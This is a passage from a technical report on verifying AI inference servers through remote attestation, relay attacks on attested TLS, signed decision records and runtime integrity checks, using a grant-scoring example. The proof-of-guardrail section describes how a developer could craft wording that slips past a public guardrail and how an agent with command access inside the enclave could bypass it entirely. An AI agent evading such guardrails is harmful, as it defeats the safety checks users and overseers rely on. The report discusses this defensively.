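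3. It checks that AMD has not revoked any of the certificates. Otherwise an attacker can keep using a key that AMD has withdrawn.
4. It checks that the firmware is recent enough. An attacker could otherwise install an old version with a published flaw and use the flaw to falsify the rest of the report.
5. It confirms that debug mode is off, on the GPU as well as the VM. If it doesn't, the host can start the approved software in debug mode and read the rubric from memory.
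6. It compares the measurements with the reference values. Without this comparison, any program in a genuine TEE will pass.
7. It confirms that the report contains a hash of the public key used for the connection. Otherwise the host can get a genuine report from the grant server and present it on a connection that ends at another machine.

The agency should send nothing confidential until all seven checks have passed. Xie and colleagues criticise existing AI gateways that let the client verify only after it has sent its request, by which time a false server would already have the text.

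### Checks that failed in practice

WhatsApp's private AI service originally omitted the nonce from its reports. Trail of Bits found that an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere. Meta now includes in each report a random nonce that the user's device sends when it opens a connection.

The same audit found a mistake in the firmware check. An AMD chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and its firmware versions, and AMD's certificate for that key records those versions. WhatsApp's software read the version from the report instead. Old firmware under an attacker's control could have put a newer version number in the report, but it couldn't have altered AMD's certificate. Meta now reads the version from the certificate. According to Meta's white paper, its server also applies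 the higher of its own minimum version and the one the user's device sends, so an outdated minimum on one side doesn't let old firmware through.

At least two systems have failed to tie the connection key properly to the evidence. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, which runs clusters of confidential VMs. Constellation tied the key to a server's TPM but not to the PCR values, so an insider at the cloud provider could have added a server they controlled to a customer's cluster. In August 2026, Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, disclosed that its verifier could accept AMD reports in which the field for this key was empty or missing.

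Tests that use only valid reports won't reveal mistakes like these. Trail of Bits recommends also testing with malicious inputs and misbehaving components. For the grant server, that would mean sending the verifier reports that each contain one fault and confirming that it rejects every one.

### Passport and background check

RFC 9334 (Birkholz and colleagues) names three parties to a check. The *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence, the *verifier* evaluates the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. In the example, the attester is the confidential VM, and the relying party is the agency's case system, which accepts or rejects scores.

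RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the *passport* flow, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to relying parties. In the *background check* flow, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier and waits for the result.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an encrypted model-hosting service, has examples of both. A program called a proxy runs on the customer's side and refuses to send any data until the check succeeds:

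| | Background check (AMD servers) | Passport (Intel servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the nonce | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority, a verification service run by Intel |
| Who judges the evidence | The proxy, with NVIDIA's service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority |
| What the proxy receives | The evidence itself | A token signed by Intel |
| How recent the result is | New each time the proxy fetches the server's encryption key | A few minutes old at most |

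The passport flow is convenient when many parties need the same result, because each only has to check a signature. But they have to trust Intel's judgement as well as its processors. Intel offers proof that its verification service runs unmodified code, which helps protect against a rogue operator of the service. That proof comes from Intel's own SGX enclaves, so it doesn't protect against Intel itself.

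A relying party that accepts tokens also has to check which policy Intel applied, because even a token issued under a policy that allowed any kernel would have a valid signature. Each token includes the policy's name and hash.

The background check suits the agency better while the server is running, since the agency can demand new evidence at any time. It is less useful for convincing an applicant. Cohere explains that on AMD servers, the proxy records the result in a token signed with its own key. If the agency ran the proxy, the applicant would have only the agency's word for the result, so Bicakci's advice to have someone else run the verifier applies here too.

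### Releasing a key only after a successful check

The agency can make the server unusable until the server's report passes. To do this, the agency encrypts the rubric and the private model weights and gives the decryption key to a *key broker*, a service that releases the key only to a machine whose report passes.

Sealing also ties a key to approved software, but the server's own TPM releases the key if the PCR values match those fixed in advance. A remote broker can also account for certificates that AMD has recently revoked. The broker must encrypt the key so that only the VM that produced the report can read it, or the host could copy the key in transit.

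Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* uses the example of a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer. The company sends the customer the encrypted weights and gives the key to a broker, which itself runs in a confidential VM. The customer can run the model with the approved program but can't extract the weights with a different one.

Confidential AI's clusters run many containers inside each confidential VM, and the launch measurement doesn't cover them. A broker that checked only that measurement would give one container another's key, so the company had to add a separate identity for each workload. The agency can avoid most of this problem by running only the scoring service in its VM, because the agency's baseline already includes that container's hash.

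### Four results for the grant server

Suppose the server has an AMD processor and a virtual TPM, so the kernel's hash appears in an event log that the verifier can replay. The values below are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Check | Required | Full match | Outdated firmware | Unknown kernel | Wrong machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The one just sent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
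| Certificates | Lead to AMD, none revoked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware version | 24 or later | 24 | **22** | 24 | 24 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Launch measurement | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| Kernel hash | c41e | c41e | c41e | **90bd** | c41e |
| Connection key | Same as in the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip identity | On the agency's list | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
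| Decryption key | | Released | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

With a *full match*, the broker releases the key and the case system accepts scores from the server.

If the check reports *outdated firmware*, matching measurements are no reassurance, because flawed firmware could have falsified them. The agency should ask the hosting company to install the update and then check again. If AMD announced the flaw only yesterday, the company probably hasn't had time to update. If the flaw has been public for months, the agency also needs to consider whether someone exploited it to alter earlier scores.

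The unknown kernel could be a routine update or an intruder's version. The agency can look for the hash 90bd among the kernels its Linux distribution has released. If it finds the hash there, it can test that kernel and add it to the baseline. If it doesn't, it should treat the server as compromised. Staff should never clear the alarm by copying the hash from the failing server into the list of reference values, because that would approve whatever the server is running.

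In the last case, a genuine AMD machine is running the approved software, but it isn't one of the servers the agency rented. Someone has redirected the connection, perhaps to a machine whose hardware they can physically attack. The seven basic checks all pass, and only the chip identity reveals the problem. Meta guards against this by publishing the identities of its authorised servers in its transparency log.

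A list of chips is harder to maintain for a rented server, because the hosting company has to supply it and may move the VM to another machine during maintenance. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes having the machine prove which organisation it belongs to. That would help if the agency trusts the company's buildings but fears being redirected to a machine elsewhere. It wouldn't help against the company's own staff.

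### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, an attacker uses a genuine report from one machine to get a client to accept a connection to a different machine. Tying the report to the right key should prevent this, but recent research has shown that a common way of doing so is weak.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, starts with a *handshake* in which the two ends agree on keys. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report. In many designs the server sends the report during the handshake, inside its certificate. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the version that Cocos AI used. Its report contained this value:

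H(certificate's public key || nonce)

The certificate's key only signs the handshake. The encryption keys come from a separate exchange called Diffie–Hellman, in which the client sends a public value g^x and the server sends g^y. Each end can then compute the shared secret g^xy, but an eavesdropper who knows neither x nor y cannot. Suppose someone at the hosting company wants to take over the agency's connection:

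1. The agency's client sends a nonce. The attacker intercepts it and passes it to the genuine grant server.
2. The server creates a new certificate key and returns a valid report covering that key and the nonce.
3. The attacker extracts the private half of the certificate key from the VM.
4. The attacker sends the client the genuine certificate and report, together with the attacker's own exchange value, g^z, signed with the stolen key.
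5. The client finds nothing wrong and computes the shared secret g^xz, which the attacker can also compute.

The value in the report depends on neither y nor z, so the report fits the attacker's connection as well as the server's. The attacker can read the proposals and return invented scores, and the agency will still have a report that matches its baseline. Checking the chip identity doesn't help, because the report comes from the grant server.

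*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises a formal analysis of this weakness. The full paper is *Intra-handshake.fail* (Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference). They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test four values that a report could include: the nonce built into TLS, a separate attestation nonce, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, and the server's public key. They also tested three combinations of these. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks.

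The underlying problem is that the keys for protecting the application's data don't exist yet when the server has to produce its report, so the report can't refer to them.

### How serious the weakness is

The weakness in Cocos AI is CVE-2026-33697. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the certificate's private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

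Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, accept the finding but point out that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. Cocos AI also creates a new key for each connection, so an attacker has to obtain it before the client times out. An attacker who can do that can probably also read the rubric from the VM's memory.

The attacker may not always need to read memory. Sardar and colleagues note that a VM with a poor source of random numbers could create predictable keys. They cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They don't show that the flaw exposed any attested TLS system, but it makes the risk less remote than it would be if an attacker had to break into the TEE.

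They go too far in concluding from severity scores that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The relay weakness has a score of 7.5 out of 10, against 5.9 or less for the hardware attacks they list, but this doesn't mean that a relay attack is easier to carry out. An attacker generally needs a hardware attack or something similar to get the key first.

The affected projects responded differently:

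| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Accepted the finding and changed its method in version 0.9.0; disclosed two further critical flaws in August 2026 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved attestation to after the handshake |
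| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues; Meta's October white paper still describes a report tied to a nonce and the certificate's key |

Trail of Bits had audited Meta's service without finding the relay weakness. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods, which are better suited to finding this kind of flaw.

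### Tying the report to the connection

The most direct fix is to request the report after the handshake. By then, the client and server can both derive a value from the connection's shared secret, and the server can include that value in its report. A relay attacker has one connection to the client and another to the genuine server, so the value in the report doesn't match the client's and the check fails. The client has to wait for the report before it sends anything confidential.

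Cocos AI kept the report in the handshake but now ties it to secrets from the connection. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes this as the best practical protection available within the handshake. This method ties the report to the keys that protect the handshake, but not to the keys that later protect the application's data.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead puts a hash of the server's exchange value, g^y, in the report, and the client compares this with the value it received. In the example, the client would have received g^z, so the check would fail. The design works with existing TLS software, but it relies on the VM's approved kernel to identify which connection produced the value. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a shared secret can prevent relay attacks, and g^y is public. This method was not among the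 seven they tested, so the agency would be wise to wait for a formal analysis.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends checking the VM first, then giving it a secret and using that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way. The method avoids fitting a report into the handshake, but the secret still has to reach the VM safely. If the sender encrypts it with a key that an attacker has already extracted, the attacker gets the secret.

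The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a working group on the problem and two main proposals. The IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) sends the evidence after the handshake and supports both the passport and background check flows. Trail of Bits recommended this kind of design after its WhatsApp audit. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) keeps attestation in the handshake. It has since added a later round of attestation, which Sardar and colleagues say may stop relay attacks but makes the first round unnecessary. Both proposals were still drafts in summer 2026. An earlier draft that used the handshake method was withdrawn by its authors in July.

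The agency controls both the scoring software and the program that connects to it, so it can request the report after the handshake without waiting for a standard.

### Dependence on signature algorithms

All these checks assume that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. If someone could do this for the keys that AMD's chips use, they could sign a report containing any measurements, without access to a server. Revoking one chip's certificate wouldn't help, because every chip using the same algorithm would be affected.

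On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public but named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether attestation keys are affected. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are also meant to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

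The attestation schemes described here use older signature methods that are not post-quantum. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX sign their reports with ECDSA, which relies on elliptic curves. Intel Trust Authority signs the tokens in Cohere's passport flow with a form of RSA, and Meta and Cocos AI use elliptic curves for their certificate keys. The agency should assume that its server's reports also lack post-quantum signatures unless the hardware maker documents otherwise.

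Changing the signing algorithm is harder for a processor than for a website, whose owner can install a new certificate in minutes. The chip's firmware does the signing, using a key derived from a secret built into the hardware. A new algorithm would require at least new firmware and new certificates from the maker, and possibly a new chip.

The maker's certificates, the verifier's tokens and the reference values all need post-quantum signatures too. If the processor signed its report with a post-quantum method but the verifier still signed its result with RSA, an attacker able to break RSA could forge the result.

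A post-quantum label doesn't guarantee that a signature method is secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The attack affected no production systems, but it is a good reason to ask suppliers for NIST's finished post-quantum standards instead of newer candidates.

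Old reports also need protection, because someone who breaks the signature algorithm in a few years could forge a report and date it to this year's funding round. The agency can guard against this by entering each report's hash in a transparency log on receipt. A report forged later would have no log entry from this year, even if its signature passed verification.

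## Linking each decision to the verified code

A passing attestation report shows that the grant server is running the approved software, but it doesn't cover any particular application or score. Suppose the agency tells an applicant that the server gave their proposal 58 out of 100. The applicant can check the report and still have no evidence that the server produced the 58 from the full proposal. An employee could have typed in the number, changed the score after it left the VM, or given the model a copy of the proposal with two pages missing.

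The software in the VM can close this gap by giving each score a *signed decision record* that links the score to its input, the model and the measured software.

### What goes into a record

| Field | What it contains | What someone could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Root hash of the model file and any adapters | Use another model loaded on the same server |
| Prompt and rubric | Hash of the text | Use last year's rubric |
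| Settings | Hash of the sampling settings | Make scores more random and keep a convenient one |
| Submitted file | Hash of the file the applicant uploaded | Score a different file |
| Model input | Hash of the exact text the model read | Drop pages on the way to the model |
| Output | Hash of the score and written assessment | Change the score later |
| Counter | The record's place in the server's sequence | Delete an unwanted result |
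| Time | Timestamp from an outside service | Backdate a score |
| Attestation report | Hash of the report that names the signing key | Use a key made outside the TEE |

The signature covers all these fields. When the VM starts, the scoring program creates a new signing key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It hashes the public key together with the public connection key and puts the result in the attestation report's field for guest data, because that field has to identify both keys.

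A verifier can then trace a record to its signing key, the key to the attestation report, and the report to the baseline. Signature verification fails if someone edits a record, and the measurement won't match the baseline if someone installs a program that signs invented scores. An error in the code that builds the records would produce false records with valid signatures, so the agency has to review that code as carefully as the code that runs the model.

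Someone could work out a score from its hash by guessing, so the program should add a long random value to the output before hashing it, as the agency does with its settings file. The record also needs a time source other than the VM's ordinary clock, because the host may be able to change that clock. Bicakci uses a timestamping authority, an outside service that signs a hash together with the current time.

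### From the applicant's file to the model's input

In Bicakci's design, the model receives a cleaned text version of the applicant's PDF. Software first hashes the original file, then removes hidden text, metadata and invisible characters that might carry instructions to the model. It hashes the cleaned text and lists anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the record. The TEE checks the hash of the cleaned text, adds the prompt and rubric, and hashes the full input before running the model.

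Because the cleaning happens outside the TEE, a dishonest employee could remove a page and log the hash of the shortened text. An auditor can catch this by cleaning the original file again and comparing the hashes, if the cleaning software always gives the same result. The agency could avoid the problem by running that software inside the VM.

Bicakci's verifier compares the hash of the original file with the copy in the agency's submission system. That doesn't help if someone at the agency replaced both. The agency should give applicants the hash when they upload their files, so they can compare it themselves.

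### One refusal, checked against the log

Suppose an applicant receives a refusal letter that gives a score of 58 and cites record 414. The log contains these entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Counter | Submitted file | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 411 | 5b07 | e2c9 |
| 412 | a3f0 | 17be |
| 413 | 90d4 | c85a |
| 414 | a3f0 | 6f25 |

1. The applicant hashes the uploaded file and gets a3f0, which matches record 414.
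2. An independent verifier checks the record's signature and attestation report, then compares the measurements with the baseline that was valid that day.
3. The agency gives the verifier the score, the assessment and the random value. Together they hash to 6f25, so the approved software did produce the 58.
4. The verifier searches the log for a3f0 and also finds record 412. The agency has to disclose that output too, and it turns out to be a score of 71.

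The server ran the approved software both times. The model's output varies between runs, and somebody scored the proposal twice and used the lower result. There may be an innocent reason, such as a fault in the first run, but the agency now has to explain why. If the applicant had seen only record 414, everything would have looked correct.

Deleting record 412 would leave a gap between 411 and 413. Nobody could hide the gap by renumbering the later records, because their signatures cover the counter.

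Someone could still disguise a trial run by changing a comma in the file, which would change its hash. The verifier should therefore match every record to a submitted application and ask about any that don't match. Someone could also delete the newest record without leaving a gap. To prevent this, the scoring program can enter each record in a transparency log and withhold the score until it receives an inclusion proof.

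Restarting the VM creates a new key and resets the counter to 1, so an employee could run a second approved server in private and publish only the results they liked. But each server needs the rubric's decryption key, and the key broker can log every release. The verifier can then check that each server that received the decryption key has a series of records. This works only if someone outside the agency runs the broker. The agency could still run the model on an ordinary computer, but that computer couldn't produce a valid record.

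### Linking a score to an earlier audit

A record identifies the model without showing whether anyone has tested it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to link each reply to the result of an earlier test. It has three protocols:

- **Prepare**, which is optional, compresses the model inside a TEE by storing its weights with fewer bits. The TEE signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
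- **AttestableAudit** loads the model, the test program and the test data into a TEE. The model's owner and the auditor each encrypt their files for the TEE, so neither sees the other's. The TEE runs the test, signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of all three, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
- **Inference** fetches that statement and stops if the loaded model's hash doesn't match it. For every prompt, the TEE signs a statement linking the model, prompt, reply and test result.

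An auditor could use this to test the grant model on a secret set of proposals, for example to see whether it favours applicants from famous universities. The agency couldn't tune the model to the test proposals, and each applicant could confirm that the audited model was the one that scored their application.

The Prepare protocol is less convincing when the owner audits the compressed model but deploys the original. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit a valid approximation, but the signed hashes only show that one model came from the other. In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and the uncompressed model answered 58.9%. The runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so compression may not explain the whole difference.

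Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model the same size as the grant agency's, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, summarising and toxic content:

| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but $5.80 is about 48 times $0.12. The 21.7 figure matches the CPU run without an enclave, so it excludes the cost of the protection. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, and the later tests on confidential GPUs showed losses of only a few percent with well-configured software.

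### What newer designs sign, and at what cost

Bicakci's paper describes a design but doesn't measure its performance. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built and timed a similar system using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For each reply, the system hashes the query, the model, the tokenizer and the response, and includes the GPU's attestation evidence. In a chat, it also hashes the earlier exchanges, since they affect the next reply. The grant server can avoid this extra step by scoring each application in a fresh session.

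The definition for a single reply doesn't include a system prompt or sampling settings, so the agency would have to add them or put them in the query. Asokan's talk on the same work, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, shows a configuration field for chat sessions.

With Llama-3.1-8B, attestation roughly tripled the time for a single prompt, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. It lengthened a session of 50 prompts by 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads of 66% and 11%, calculated as shares of the total time with attestation. Hashing took 27 or 28 seconds in both cases, presumably because most of that time was spent on the model file, whose size doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

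The server can hash the weights once at start-up instead of for every reply. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that this took 58–65 seconds for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The grant server already has a root hash from dm-verity and can copy it into each record.

Duddu and He also compared two ways of signing results. In their question-answering test, requesting a new hardware report for the results added 0.07–0.13% to the running time, while attesting a signing key once and reusing it added 0.003–0.005%. They can also put a batch of results in a hash tree and sign its root. With 1,000 applications in a batch, each applicant would need about ten hashes to check their own record and wouldn't see anyone else's.

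Their record of a reply includes the system prompt. If a filter then checks or rewrites the reply, the TEE signs a separate statement for each step. The grant server would need separate statements too if it used an output filter. Otherwise, the hash of the model's output wouldn't match the edited assessment the applicant received.

### A genuine guardrail that its operator can defeat

A *guardrail* is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that proves a particular open-source guardrail ran before a user received a reply. The enclave's measurement covers the guardrail's code, and the signed report contains a hash of the user's message and the reply. The developer's agent, which plans and carries out tasks, stays private.

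The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Verification detected every simulated change to the guardrail, the report or the reply. Generating replies and running the guardrail took 25–38% longer than without an enclave, and producing each report took another tenth of a second.

They warn against treating this as proof of safety. Since the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can look for wording that gets past it, then show users a valid proof alongside a harmful reply. The enclave doesn't measure the private agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail entirely. Guardrails also make mistakes when no one is trying to evade them, and in the tests the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages.

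The test agent also sent all its model calls to outside services. The enclave's measurement covered the code that made the calls, but not the model that produced the replies. A grant agency that put only its scoring program in a TEE and used a hosted model would have the same gap in its records.

### Checking the computation instead

An auditor with access to the weights, rubric and application could run the model again and compare the results. The original server wouldn't need a TEE for this, but even a faithful rerun can give a different answer.

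Fixing the random numbers used for sampling removes one cause of differing outputs between runs. Another cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

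A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of GPU and on how many requests it is handling. Different splits can change the results, usually by a tiny amount. But if two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may change with it. An auditor who compared hashes of the outputs would then wrongly accuse an honest server. The auditor can still compare the token scores, which may expose a crude substitution. A signed record avoids the problem because it covers the output the server produced, so nobody has to reproduce that output.

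Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, allow for rounding by comparing intermediate results within a tolerance. Their system, AFTUNE, works like this for a single output:

1. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs. It saves the values that pass between groups of the model's layers and sends their hashes to the client.
2. The client then chooses which groups to check, so the provider can't know in advance where to behave honestly.
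3. A TEE recomputes only those groups from the saved values and compares the results.

The TEE can be much smaller than the model. The chance of catching tampering is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of pieces checked and k is the number of altered pieces. If a provider altered 100 pieces out of 1,000 and the client checked 10 at random, the client would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If the provider altered only one piece, the chance would be 1%. Spot checks therefore suit a customer worried about routine cheating better than an applicant worried about one refusal. The agency could let applicants who appeal have every piece of their computation checked.

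An attacker could also hide small changes within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, ordinary rounding errors were often as large as the changes needed to alter the output. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so they recommend at least that precision for checking outputs. Switching to 32-bit numbers would double the memory for the grant model's weights to about 32 gigabytes.

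They add that a provider rarely has time to work out a malicious change while a customer waits for a reply. The grant agency shouldn't rely on this time pressure, because scoring a funding round may take days.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can prove that a computation is correct without revealing the model's weights. It doesn't require trust in a hardware maker, but it is far too slow for this use. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an assessment of 300 tokens would take about three days. Asokan reports about 13 minutes for an inference proof. Bicakci treats these proofs as a medium-to-long-term alternative to TEEs.

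| Evidence | What the verifier relies on | Main cost | Effect of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The TEE and the measured software | Running the model in a TEE | None |
| Full rerun | The auditor's own machine, with access to the model and rubric | A second run for each decision | Honest results may differ |
| Spot checks | A small TEE and a suitable tolerance | Storing and hashing intermediate values | Small changes may hide within the tolerance |
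| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Minutes per token for large models | The proof's arithmetic may not match the GPU's exactly |

Signed records are the practical choice for the grant server, with reruns of a few applications as a cross-check. Signed records depend most on the hardware, because an attacker who can forge attestation reports can also forge records.

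### What a valid record leaves open

A record establishes which input the model received, but not whether that input is true. If an applicant invents a publication, the record will contain the correct hash of a false proposal. The record will also show which wrong figures the model received if the conversion software misreads a budget table, which would at least help the applicant find the error.

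A record also does not show that the model is fair. Adding an audit result, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, shows how the model did on one test, but the model may still treat other groups or unusual subjects badly.

The model's reasons are harder to establish. Its written assessment is another output, so a signature proves that the model produced it, but not that it describes how the model reached the score. *Beyond Training* raises the same problem with the step-by-step reasoning that some models display, because current evidence doesn't show that this reasoning faithfully describes the computation behind the answer.

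The record also ends with the score, because in Bicakci's design the human panel records its funding decision separately, along with any disagreement with the model. An applicant whose proposal scored 71 but was refused would need the panel's record to find out why.

### Which providers offer signed records

None of the four largest services that *Beyond Training* examined in September 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered zero-knowledge proofs or a certificate linking each output to its input, model and TEE. The closest feature was a signature that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning. It lets the provider confirm that nobody altered the reasoning before sending it back in a later request, but it doesn't give an outsider independent proof of which model ran.

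Several smaller companies do offer signed replies, according to their own documentation:

| Provider | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Phala | A signature made with a key created in the TEE, covering hashes of the request and response |
| NEAR AI | A hardware-signed attestation for each request to a model hosted in a TEE |
| OpenGradient | A signature on every response from its TEE gateway |
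| NanoGPT | A receipt for some replies, depending on the route and type of request |

Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes a setup nearly identical to the grant server's, in which the attestation report names the key that signs each result. Customers still have to check the signatures. Phala's *Verify Signature* warns that ordinary web clients don't do this and directs customers to special software. Phala also advises new clients to verify the full receipt, which contains more than the two hashes.

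NEAR AI adds a token from Intel's verification service, so customers don't have to rely only on NEAR AI's own check. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* lets customers check a signature in their browser without sending the data to a server. A gateway's signature shows only what passed through the gateway, so a customer also needs evidence that the intended model was behind it.

On 19 November 2026, NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* listed eight model options as temporarily unavailable because its verification check was blocking requests to them. Blocking requests is inconvenient, but safer than sending replies without the promised evidence.

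These services don't share one format. Guan (2026) proposes AEX, an addition to existing interfaces that signs a link between a customer's request and the reply. The proposal is partly a response to audits that found unofficial resellers whose services don't behave as claimed. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a July draft, defines a standard receipt that also identifies the model and comes from software inside a TEE. Its signature method, Ed25519, isn't post-quantum, so an agency that adopted the format should log each receipt promptly, as it does its attestation reports.

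## Keeping the check valid while the system runs

An attestation report describes the grant server's software as it was when loaded. A TEE keeps the host from changing that software in memory afterwards, but an intruder who exploits a bug in a running program can still change it without modifying any files.

### One day on the grant server

Suppose the agency runs its PDF conversion software inside the confidential VM, and one applicant submits a file designed to attack it.

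| Time | Event | Does the 8:05 report still describe the server? |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The VM starts, and the kernel checks the weights as the inference engine loads them | |
| 8:05 | The agency checks the report and releases the key to the rubric | Yes |
| 9:40 | A malformed PDF exploits a bug in the conversion software and runs the attacker's code | No |
| 9:41 | That code changes a line of the rubric in memory | No |
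| 11:00 | Staff load a new adapter for arts proposals | No |
| 14:30 | A bit flips in GPU memory and changes one of the weights | No |
| 16:00 | The agency requests a new report, which passes | No |
| 20:00 | The VM restarts from the approved files | The agency needs a new report, which will be accurate |

The 16:00 report is fresh and correctly signed. But a launch measurement never changes while the VM runs, so requesting it again mostly confirms that the VM started from the right software that morning.

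Every score after 9:41 is suspect, yet each may have a valid signed record. The signing key is in the VM's memory, so if the attacker's code reaches the scoring program, it can sign anything. The restart removes that code and most of the evidence of it. If nobody fixes the bug, the same PDF will work again the next day.

### Verified disks and measured files

A read-only disk checked with dm-verity stops the intruder from making the change permanent, so restarting the server always returns it to the approved files. It doesn't cover programs already in memory or places the server must write to, such as temporary directories.

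Linux's *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA), which dates from 2004, closes part of this gap. The kernel logs the hash of each file that IMA's policy covers and extends PCR 10, so an intruder who downloads and runs a program should leave an entry that nobody can remove until the next restart.

This records the file without blocking it. A second mode, *appraisal*, compares the file's hash with a stored value and can refuse access if they differ. According to IMA documentation, the kernel updates the stored hash after a program finishes writing to the file. Appraisal by hash therefore detects edits made to the disk from another machine, but not an intruder's edits to a writable settings file through the running system. A signature made on another machine is safer because the server doesn't have the key needed to make a new one.

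IMA's record also has gaps. In February 2025 Nicholas Wang, who was studying file monitoring at the University of Illinois, described several to the Linux developers responsible for it:

- IMA normally logs an unchanged file once per boot. An intruder could run a program from a directory that the verifier ignores, then move it to one that the verifier checks. If both directories are on the same file system, running it again adds no entry.
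- After an update, the old version of a program may already be in the log. If someone runs a leftover copy of it, flaws included, nothing new appears.
- If someone runs a script directly, IMA measures the script. If they pass it to an interpreter as an argument, IMA may measure only the interpreter.

The last gap matters most for the grant server, because developers write much of the software around language models in Python, an interpreted language. Measuring every file that any program reads would close the gap, but Wang expected the result to be unmanageable and unbearably slow. He suggested that interpreters should report to IMA which files they treat as code.

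A hostile host could also swap a file on the disk after IMA has hashed it. dm-verity catches this if it checks every read, which is a good reason to use both.

IMA runs inside the kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can falsify later measurements. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that the many proposed extensions to IMA have the same weakness. Runtime measurement registers have a similar weakness. The scoring program can record an adapter in a register before loading it, but an intruder who controls the program can load a second adapter without recording it.

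One partial answer is to measure a program just before it does something important. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for applications that call an SGX enclave. The enclave's own report doesn't identify the calling application, so a separate program hashes the application's code at the time of the call. The design still depends on the kernel and the measuring program remaining intact after boot.

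### Repeated checks with Keylime

*Keylime* is an open-source system that repeats the check for as long as a machine runs. A program on the machine, called the agent, sends the IMA log and freshly signed PCR values to a remote verifier. If a log entry isn't on the verifier's list, the verifier can signal other systems to stop trusting the machine.

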